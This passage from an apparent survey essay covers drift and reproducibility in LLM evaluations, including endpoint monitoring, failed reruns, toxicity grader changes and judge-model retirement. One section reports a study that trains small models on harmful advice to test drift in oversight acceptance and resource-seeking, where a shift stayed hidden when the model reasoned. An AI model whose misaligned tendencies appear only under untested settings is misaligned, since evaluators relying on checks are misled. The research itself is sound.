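With only two test dates, researchers can't tell a sudden change from a gradual one, or a lasting change from a brief one. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's assistant, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each rated the long-term effect of 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Vasilyev ran every prompt twice in a row in fresh chats, which gave a separate measure of noise for each day.

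Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. This increase is probably an effect of the prompt rather than drift, because Vasilyev shuffled the items every day but kept the same order for both of that day's runs. Over the following 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

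The behaviour of Mistral's service changed abruptly on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version. Mistral doesn't say which model the new version runs.

| Mistral's daily averages | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on actions (characters) | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Size of action scores, ignoring the sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence in action scores (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
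| Difference between two runs on one day | 0.66 | 0.46 |

On every day after the switch, both comment length and confidence were outside the range recorded on the days before it. The main sign of the change in the interface was a renamed option. Mistral moved its customers in phases starting on 14 September, so two people who asked the same question on the same day may have reached different systems.

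The Claude models changed only temporarily. On six days in September, Sonnet 5 gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and on those days its comments were about 16% longer and its scores for the reforms were lower. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of a change, but the shift in scores on the same days supports them. Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days between 15 and 21 September and returned to normal on the 22nd, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev found no documented cause. Vasilyev identified the five days only after seeing the data, which can exaggerate an effect, and so also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. Eleven of the twelve measures still differed significantly.

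Testing on several dates is much more informative than testing on two. Someone who tested these two Claude models only on 14 and 29 September would have missed both episodes, and someone who ran the second test on 19 September instead of 29 September would have found a real difference that was gone by the end of the month.

Vasilyev used consumer chat services, which can add hidden instructions, web search and routing between models. The study does not show that the same episodes also occurred on Anthropic's API or Bedrock. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between chat interfaces and APIs, with GPT-4o scoring nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT.

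### Monitoring endpoints through token probabilities

Running a full benchmark every day is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Along with each token, some APIs return the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These can reveal a shift even when the same token still wins. The researchers send a single letter, "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities. They then average them for each candidate token over two sets of requests and calculate

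S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the two sets and n is the number of tokens. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. Gao and colleagues' comparison of full replies would cost $146 at the same frequency.

They monitored 189 endpoints from ten hosts every hour for more than four months, comparing each day's 24 replies with the next 24. Because log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they counted only jumps with S above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the candidates' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

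| Host | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten hosts | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

If changes came at random at the overall rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of at least one change within three months and a 58% chance within a year. But the rate varies too much between hosts to apply to any particular one. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so a hosted model can change even when its weights are downloadable. The other three include changes to xAI's Grok 4 and to GPT-4o on Azure. OpenAI's own endpoints had no large changes in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 0.4 a year.

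The main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output tokens. It uses the near-ties between tokens that cause noise at temperature 0. For two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ at temperature T, the software picks the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)), which is 50% if the scores are equal. If a small update then raises z₁ by 0.01, the probability rises to only 50.2% at T = 1, but to more than 99.99% at T = 0.001. If one token was already well ahead, the update would make no visible difference at low temperature.

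The researchers find suitable prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They tried this on 131 endpoints covering 78 models, and for most endpoints the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. To check an endpoint later, they resend the inputs they kept and compare the mix of answers. The method depends on a low temperature, so it could work for many closed models but not for the newer ones that reject a temperature setting.

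### How many questions a drift test needs

These monitoring methods can show that something changed, but not whether a benchmark score fell. For that, researchers have to run the benchmark again with enough questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and a researcher tests it before and after with two independent sets of n questions. The standard error of the difference is √([0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25]/n), or √(0.3475/n). To detect the fall 80% of the time while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-alarm limit, and 0.84, for the 80% detection rate (the test's power). This gives

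n = 2.8² × 0.3475 / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 questions in each run.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Using the same questions in both runs can greatly reduce the number needed, because hard questions are then hard in both runs and no longer add to the difference. If a share d of the answers change between right and wrong, and the net fall is Δ, the number of questions needed is n = 2.8² × (d − Δ²)/Δ². For example, if 7% of questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, d is 0.09, Δ is 0.05, and about 275 questions are enough. If noise also makes many other answers change in both directions, d rises and much of the reduction disappears. In the extreme case where the two runs' answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, d is 0.35 and the formula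 gives 1,090 again.

A benchmark of a few dozen questions is too small to detect modest declines, even when answers are compared question by question. Suppose a model answers 40 questions once on each of two dates. If nothing has changed, any answer that differs is as likely to have got worse as better. Five answers getting worse and none getting better would not be significant at the 5% level, because five changes would all go in the same direction 6.25% of the time by chance. Six would be significant, which is a fall of 15 points. With the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and independent runs, the smallest fall from 80% that a researcher could reliably detect is about 12 points.

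Asking each question many times averages out run-to-run noise, so it can show that an endpoint now answers those particular questions differently, but not that the model would do worse on other questions of the same kind. For OrgForge-IT, 50 repeats before and after would reveal a large change in how often a model accuses Chris, but they would still cover only one fictional employee.

### Testing a drift test for false alarms

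Kaplan used these ideas in a test of whether a model's tendencies have shifted, such as its tendency to accept human oversight or to seek more resources than a task needs. The two main sets have 30 questions each, and each question has six wordings. Different wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so the analysis treats the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent.

To check for false alarms, Kaplan compared pairs of samples from the same unchanged model. The 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero in about 5% of such comparisons, and on the resource-seeking questions it did in two out of 40. The two samples typically differed by about three points. Kaplan then created real drift by training two small open-weight models on data with increasing shares of harmful medical advice.

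The smallest detectable shift depended on the questions and the model. On the resource-seeking questions, it was about three points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time and up to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, which is consistent with the calculation for small benchmarks.

Some changes did not appear at the model's normal settings. When Kaplan trained the Qwen model on data that were 75% harmful and let it reason before answering, its resource-seeking score was indistinguishable from that of a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points worse. An unchanged score is therefore evidence only about the settings tested. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately in small models, so the results can't show how often commercial updates have hidden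 effects.

In the study, readings of one unmodified model also differed by up to about three points between rented servers, so results can vary this much without drift. Kaplan could spot this by running the original model in every session as a control, but someone testing a closed model has no frozen copy to use this way.

A study that finds no drift should state how large a change it could have missed, which can be estimated from Ovcharov's data. Haiku 4.5 changed 5.3% of its 8,128 answers between the August and November runs, though its score hardly moved. Even if every changed answer had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.26 points, so a change of more than one point in the score is very unlikely.

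A team that tests an unchanged endpoint every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year. It needs either a stricter threshold, like the one in the log-probability study, or a second test soon after each alarm to see whether the apparent change persists.

### What a confirmed change leaves unexplained

A change in a benchmark score that isn't noise can have several causes. The developer may have replaced the weights, the host may have updated its software or introduced a bug, like those that affected Claude in 2025, or someone may have edited a hidden instruction. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update. The score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If a second model grades the answers,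 a change in the grader can also look like drift in the model under test.

The details of a change sometimes hint at its cause. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text and not in the weights. Dates can help too, as they did with Mistral. A researcher can also test the same closed model on two hosts throughout. If both change on the same day, new weights are a more likely explanation, and if only one does, the cause is probably in that host's set-up.

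Hosts could confirm whether an endpoint changed, but they don't always do so. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

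## Attempts to rerun or rescore published studies

Researchers who test for drift save their prompts and settings for reuse. Researchers running ordinary studies often don't, so anyone trying to repeat one may find missing code or an unnamed model version before calling the endpoint. Several groups have still revisited published studies, some by sending the original prompts to a model again and others by scoring the old answers with a newer grader.

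### Eighty-five software-engineering papers

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat studies from two 2024 software-engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE. They started with the 78 ICSE papers that reported experiments with language models, then added seven ASE papers that had a badge for shared materials from the ACM, a computing society. Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. They got only five of the 18 to run.

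They ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They then checked whether each published figure fell within the middle 95% of their own results. No study passed on every figure.

| Task in the original study | Published figures compared with the new runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 79.9% success from Python, against 45.6–55.3%; 85.5% from Go, against 50.1–54.5% | not reproduced |
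| Summarizing code | none within the range | not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | 5 of 26 within the range | not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | about two-thirds within the range | partly reproduced |
| Turning system logs into structured records | 25 of 32 within the range | partly reproduced |

The roughly 30-point gap in the first row doesn't prove that the original figures were wrong. The paper named its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot and used the one from June 2023. They also had to assemble the software that runs the translated programs. In four of the five studies, they either did not know the original snapshot or used a later one. Those four attempts are therefore closer to replications than to reruns, and a mismatch could come from the original study, the model or the repairs.

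The code-summary study's values did not reproduce, and neither did one of its findings. The study had proposed adding automatically extracted facts about the code to the prompt, and reported that this improved the summaries. In the new runs, the addition still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. Angermeir and colleagues suspect that a newer version of GPT-3.5 needs different prompts. Only five figures in the study of search patterns matched, but those outside the range still showed the same trends.

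A noisy study can also pass this test more easily than a stable one, because its reruns cover a wider range. In the study of security flaws, the precision of one set-up varied between 50% and 82% over 30 identical runs. The published 75.2% falls inside that range, but so would many other figures. The log study's results barely varied, so a published score of 0.995 missed a range that began at 0.996. Six of that study's seven misses were smaller than 0.02.

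Retired models were a common obstacle, but not the main one. Among the 18 studies, Angermeir and colleagues list six with missing files, six with conflicting versions of software libraries, five with code errors and five with retired models. Two of the five studies with retired models still ran in part. The code-summary study had mostly used code-davinci-002, and the search-pattern study had used text-davinci-003. The other three did not run at all, but each had at least one other listed fault, such as broken code, so restoring the retired models would not have been enough to rescue any of the 13 studies that failed to run.

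Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. A programmer can repair broken code, and an author may still have a missing file, but nobody outside OpenAI can recover code-davinci-002. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original authors for help, so some of the 13 may be recoverable. Money was rarely a problem, since 30 runs cost $30 to $40 for four of the five studies.

About a year after ACM reviewers had awarded papers a badge for reusable materials, half of those papers no longer met the badge's requirements or never had. Angermeir and colleagues also wanted to test OpenAI's promise that dated model snapshots stay stable, but too few papers named the snapshot they used.

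Incomplete reporting was already common in ChatGPT's first year. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) checked 212 papers and preprints that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 up to early October 2023. About 91% gave their prompts and 53% linked to a usable code repository. Only 40% of the peer-reviewed papers and 23% of the preprints identified the model version, some only by giving the dates of the experiment.

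### Eight models ranked in June, four gone in July

An author who has kept all the code and data avoids most of these obstacles. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits the author's own evaluation, which had ranked eight open-weight models served by one commercial host. Each model listed and labeled the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar repeated every request two to five times to see whether the model returned the same list.

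The Jaccard index measures agreement between two lists as the number of labels they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one run returns A, B and C and the next returns A, B and D, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The average index ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, even though the prompts marked most of the rules explicitly and the models mainly had to copy them.

Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and called every endpoint again on 17 August. By then, ten of the 15 models named in the paper were no longer available. The host had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models on 15 July, less than five weeks after the last measurement.

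| Place | Model | Prompts completed | Average agreement | Resamples in which it kept its place | Still served on 17 August? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | no |
| 2 | Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | no |
| 3 | Mistral Large 675B | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | yes |
| 4 | Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | no |
| 5 | gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | yes |
| 6 | MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | yes |
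| 7 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | no |
| 8 | gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | yes |

The column of resamples shows how much each model's rank depends on which prompts were in the test. Sarkar picked prompts at random from the original 22, putting each one back before picking the next, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Sarkar then scored every model on the same sample and ranked them again, and did this 10,000 times. The last-place model stayed last in 99% of the samples, while the first-place model stayed first in only 68%.

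The evidence for MiniMax M2.1's first-place ranking is weak because the model had completed only three prompts. It returned identical lists for two of them, so its average depends on how often the third is drawn, and it scores 1.00 when only the other two appear. About 4% of the draws included none of the three, and Sarkar had to discard them. The table is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent of the eight models, but not that M2.1 was the most consistent. The resampling also varies only the choice of prompts, so it can't show whether another host would have given the same order.

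The ranking also depended on an unrecorded decision about which duplicate measurements to use. Sarkar collected the data in several rounds and measured some combinations of model and prompt more than once. The published table uses the round with the larger time budget. Using the earliest round, which is just as defensible, changes the scores of four models and lowers the share of perfectly repeated lists from 28% to 20%. Ministral and gpt-oss-20b fall to 0.69 and 0.68, so MiniMax M2.7 moves from sixth place to fourth with an unchanged score of 0.70.

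### What 293 stored outputs still allowed

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, including some from all four withdrawn models, and could therefore analyze them further without access to any endpoint. The most useful new question was whether the consistent models were also correct. On average, the models found 86% of the rules and conditions marked in the prompt, but about one in five of the items they listed as copied matched nothing marked there. Mistral Large was slightly more consistent than Ministral (0.80 against 0.77) but found fewer of the marked items (84% against 94%), so someone choosing between them by consistency ranking would have picked the less accurate model.

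The stored outputs also revealed a mistake in the analysis that a reader could not have found from the summary table alone. Sarkar had estimated how many repeats a user needs by checking when a model's average number of items settled to within a tolerance. The documentation described the tolerance as relative to the average, but the code used a fixed 0.05 items. The average settled before the last run in 50 of 98 cases under the rule in the code, and in 80 under the documented rule.

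Sarkar's program began saving outputs only after the runs on gpt-oss-20b, so these checks could not include that model. Sarkar later ran an experiment on prompts without marked rules, but only four of the original eight models were still available, too few to show whether the ranking holds for such prompts.

Sarkar's statement that nobody can re-examine the withdrawn models is true only of their endpoints, since all eight models have public weights. Gemma 3 12B is small enough to run on one data-centre GPU, and Bedrock still offered Qwen3-Coder-Next in November. Anyone could send the same 22 prompts to these models again. This would be a replication rather than an exact rerun, because Sarkar can't verify which weights or what precision the original host used, but it could test whether Gemma is still far more consistent than gpt-oss-120b.

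When a provider retires a closed model's endpoint, outsiders have no weights to run instead. If Sarkar's table had included code-davinci-002, outsiders would have only its stored outputs.

### Two developers excluded by a timeout

An earlier version of Sarkar's paper reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were "structurally" inaccessible through the host, a claim Sarkar has since withdrawn. The harness stopped waiting for a reply after 60 seconds and recorded any slower reply as a failed connection. Both companies make models that reason at length before answering, and such models can easily take that long.

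The original evidence on whether the models were accessible was mixed. DeepSeek V3.1 had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts, but Zhipu's GLM-4.7 had completed five runs, so it must have been accessible.

Sarkar then tested 11 models that the host still served. Eight failed to return a usable answer with a limit of 1,500 output tokens, but all 11 succeeded with 8,000. One took 77.7 seconds, so the original harness would have timed out and reported it as unreachable. Newer models from DeepSeek and Zhipu replied within 34 and 13 seconds, respectively, but Sarkar used a simpler prompt than the study did, so these times are weak evidence of whether the older models would have met the deadline. The timeout remains the leading explanation, but it cannot be confirmed because the host has since withdrawn the older models.

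A list of excluded models can mix facts about a platform with faults in the test harness. Flynt left Gemini out of OrgForge-IT because Bedrock did not offer it, which a reader can check in Bedrock's catalogue. A report that a model did not respond is much weaker evidence. The cause could be a short timeout, a usage quota, a missing regional prefix or an account without permission, and the same model might answer a colleague's request at once. Before accepting such an exclusion, a reader should look for the error message, the number of attempts and the time limit.

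These exclusions can also bias a ranking. A timeout removes the slowest models, which often reason the most and may be the strongest on hard questions. Sarkar's harness would have dropped these models without recording any wrong answers for them.

### Old texts and a newer Perspective API

Replacing the grader can change a study's results even when its authors have kept every output. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Many researchers have used Perspective to grade language models' outputs, but Jigsaw retrained the model behind it without offering fixed versions or announcing every update.

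In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore texts from earlier studies. Because the texts were the same, any large change in the scores had to come from Perspective.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split in two. Researchers give a model the first half and grade the continuation it writes. The published scores for the first halves date from before September 2020. When Pozzobon's team rescored those halves in February 2023, the number above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). Only 232 had moved from non-toxic to toxic.

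The dataset originally contained 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. By 2023, 5,228 sentences scored in the most toxic quarter and 48,600 in the least toxic. Benchmarks usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, so the old labels distort results even when the test is new. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic when only the continuations were rescored than when the prompts were rescored too.

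HELM, a public leaderboard with 37 models at the time, combined results from different versions of Perspective because its maintainers scored each model's text when they added the model and then kept the score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts in April 2023. On HELM's main measure, the share of texts classed as toxic, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed position. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% and fell three places. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the rescoring would have made little difference to someone looking only for the safest model.

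Research on making models less toxic was also affected, because authors often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers and scored only their own method with the current version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored published texts from six such methods and baselines. Their measure was the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. For UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, the result fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same texts. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than originally reported and DAPT, an older method, looked less toxic, so part of the apparent progress between papers had come from changes in Perspective.

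Perspective still works in early December 2026, but it will run only until 31 December, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare a new grader with these scores, but they won't be able to score a new model's text with Perspective, so they can't add that model to an old ranking on equal terms. The archive also can't restore scores from earlier versions of Perspective. If a 2021 paper reports a toxicity of 30%, a later reader can't tell how much of the difference from the archived scores comes from Perspective's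 retraining.

### When a judge model retires

Many benchmarks now use a general-purpose language model as the judge, and if that model is closed, its provider can retire it. DeepResearch Bench, a test of AI agents that write research reports, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. In May 2026, after Google announced that it would retire the model on 17 June, the maintainers compared three possible replacements on 200 reports that people had also rated. GPT-5.5 scored 71.8 for agreement with the human ratings, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 70.1. Agreement between two human raters was 68.8.

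The maintainers chose GPT-5.5 as the new judge and showed its results on a separate leaderboard. They said they would regrade the systems from their original paper, but asked everyone else to resubmit to stay on the list. They stopped accepting results from the old judge on 1 June. The reports don't depend on either judge, so they can be regraded if someone has kept them. If a team doesn't resubmit, its system drops out of the new ranking, which can change the remaining systems' ranks.

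A new judge can agree well with people on average and still rank the systems in a different order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judge models re-judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on, covering nine systems. The paper compares each judge's ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. A τ of 0.67 means that about five in six pairs are in the human order, and 0.17 means that about 58% are, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

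Even a new version of the same judge can change the results substantially. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to an older and a newer version of each of three open-weight judges and compared each version's top 30%.

| Change of judge | Share of the top 30% that changed | Share of proposal pairs tied under the change |
|---|---|---|
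| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 86% |

The Mistral result is close to chance, since a new judge picking its top 30% at random would have changed about 70% of the old selection. The newer Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a researcher who read a few of its reviews might not have noticed anything wrong. Some of the turnover in the other two rows may be noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6.

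Zhang and Yang also tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, and found that Qwen had become more lenient. If a new judge scores every proposal lower by the same amount, a researcher can correct for it, but if the new judge ranks the proposals differently, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new ranking. According to Zhang and Yang, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of a MiniMax judge.

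Model rankings can stay similar when the judge changes. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models adapt to individual users, regraded the answers of 11 models with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-5.4-mini. The new judge gave most models lower scores, but the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.91 on the main measure and 0.66 on a narrower measure that covers only questions with an answer. The main measure also includes questions without an answer, which are scored by a keyword rule instead of the judge. This probably helps explain why the main ranking changed less.

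Zhang and Yang tested open-weight judges, so they could run the old and new versions side by side, and others still can. With a closed judge, researchers have to make that comparison before the provider retires the old version. After that, they can send old reports to a new judge but can't learn how the old judge would have graded a new report.

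## Proposed remedies and what each one recovers

Researchers can compare an old judge model with its replacement only while both are still available, and most other ways of keeping a study repeatable have a similar deadline. Some critics would avoid the deadline by not using closed models in research. Others accept closed models but ask researchers to keep fuller records, or developers to provide access for longer.

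### The argument against closed models

In 2023, when the strongest language model, GPT-4, was closed, Anna Rogers proposed that a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be a "requisite baseline" in research on language processing (quoted by Willison in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*). A baseline is the model or method with which researchers compare a new one. Under this rule, researchers could still include GPT-4, but a reviewer could not insist on it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for computational linguistics conferences, now gives its reviewers similar guidance.

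In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that closed models are unsuitable for most evaluation, citing three problems.

The versioning problem is that someone repeating an evaluation may not reach the model originally tested. A provider could reduce it by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all of this. Dated snapshots partly meet the first condition, and Bedrock's 12-month minimum partly meets the second, so the clearest gap is an assurance that outsiders can check.

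A closed service may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result to credit to the model. This is the credit assignment problem. A model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one, so correct sums don't show that the model itself can add. Even if versions were fixed, researchers could compare two such services only as finished products and wouldn't learn why one did better.

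Some questions about a model can't be answered from its text output alone, which is the information restriction problem. For example, a researcher might test a model's grasp of the physical world with a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something. The test is whether the model gives "leaves", an unusual but workable filling, a higher probability than "water". A service that returns only text provides neither probability, and some APIs return probabilities only for the most likely words. Asking the model which word makes sense would be a different test, because the result would also depend on how well the model answers questions.

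Michaelov and colleagues sort research aims by how far these problems affect them.

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | yes | yes |
| Produce solutions that others can check | yes | yes |
| Measure a model's performance | only if the versioning problem is reduced | yes |
| Compare models | only if the credit assignment problem is reduced too | yes |
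| Explain behaviour from outputs | only if all three problems are reduced | yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | no | sometimes |

*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Reviews Psychology*) warns of the same risks in psychology, where researchers increasingly use language models in their methods. It recommends giving priority to open models and standardizing what researchers report.

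### What closed models can still show

The top two rows of the table cover results that outlast the model. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof and a computer checks it, the proof stays valid after the model is retired. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how AI affects people, because hundreds of millions of people use these products. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT encourages delusions has to test ChatGPT. An open-weight model can't substitute for it, and even OpenAI's API may not, since Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between the API and ChatGPT.

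The strongest models are also closed, though their lead is modest. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason for the difference is that some open-weight models have trained on public test questions.

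A lag of a few months hardly matters for a study of how prompts affect answers, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what current AI cannot do, because a stronger closed model might already be able to do it. Michaelov and colleagues reply that the lead of closed models is itself based on comparing poorly documented systems, so researchers shouldn't choose a closed model on reported performance alone. That is a good reason to distrust a lead of a point or two, but it is less convincing when several groups have found the lead with different tests.

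Their table also sets a strict standard for ordinary measurement. A score from an endpoint that later changes is still a measurement of that endpoint on that date, and it can help someone choosing a model that month. Palacios and colleagues reported their hospital results as dated measurements of this kind.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates the thing a study examines from the instruments it uses. It accepts evaluating an opaque product as a valid contribution, though a weaker one the less others can inspect the product, but it requires full disclosure of the instruments. If we count a judge model as an instrument, a closed judge is harder to justify than a closed model under test. If the provider retires the judge, nobody can add new models to the benchmark on the same terms, whereas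 retiring a tested model only prevents rerunning that model's evaluation.

### Recording identifiers, dates and settings

The guidelines, which 22 researchers wrote, require authors to report the exact model name and version, every parameter they set that affects the output, and the date of the run. They recommend also reporting the default values, any checksum or fingerprint, and the precision of a quantized model. They also require authors to publish their prompts. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which prompt formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

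The model entry lists GPT-4 version 0125-Preview on Azure, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 512 tokens, a random seed, the run date and a "system fingerprint", which OpenAI returns to identify its server configuration. If the fingerprint is different on a later date, researchers can tell that something has changed, but they cannot use the old fingerprint to request the old configuration.

A Bedrock study also needs to report the model identifier with its regional prefix, the Bedrock interface, the API version and the harness version. Flynt's table lists one model only as "Qwen3-Coder", and a full identifier would have shown which of three models that was. These details make a rerun possible while the endpoint is available. After the model is retired, it can no longer be rerun, but the details help a replicator choose a close substitute.

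Recording these details takes almost no effort, because the harness can write them to a file with every request. Getting authors to do it is harder. Baltes and colleagues would usually treat a missing version as a minor revision, whereas Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that does not deal with versioning. But by the time of review, authors who kept no logs may be unable to recover the details, and the provider may have retired the model. A checklist at submission, which Michaelov and colleagues also suggest, also comes too late unless authors have seen it before they run the experiment.

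### Publishing every raw output

Stored outputs make re-analysis possible, as Sarkar found after a host had withdrawn half of the ranked models. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing full logs of prompts and responses. They compare these logs to interview transcripts, since a person might also answer differently two months later. For agents, they want the log to include every tool call with its inputs and result, so that readers can tell whether the model or a tool caused a failure. They cite a public collection of 120 agent runs with 2,822 model interactions, and DevBench, a code-completion benchmark for which each tested model's raw answers were released.

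A useful archive also includes failures. Ovcharov could tell that a quota had caused most of Pixtral's missing answers only because Bedrock's error messages were still available. Each record should therefore include the text, the time, the error code and the reason the model stopped. If the ten verdicts on Chris were recorded this way, a reader of OrgForge-IT could recalculate the ranking in minutes under a different definition of an accusation.

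Some teams can't publish their outputs. The Texas hospital's outputs, for example, contain patient details. A provider's terms may also restrict what customers can do with generated text, so a team should read those terms before promising an archive.

Publishing raw outputs can also spoil the test, because they often reveal the questions and sometimes the answers, and a later model trained on them may score well from memory. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks in which 82.5% did nothing about this risk. They suggest holding back some of the questions and adding canary strings, unique markers whose appearance in a model's output suggests that it trained on the file. These strings can reveal a leak but can't prevent it. Keeping the whole test private gives better protection, but then outsiders have to trust its owner. Even a private test reaches the host with every run,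 and Baltes and colleagues warn that providers may use such data to improve their models.

If a program generates the test, another remedy is to generate a new one. OrgForge-IT's simulator could produce another company whose logs would be new to every model, while the old company's logs and outputs stay public. The new test might be easier or harder than the old one, though, so the two sets of scores would not be directly comparable.

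### Adding an open-weight model and pinning its weights

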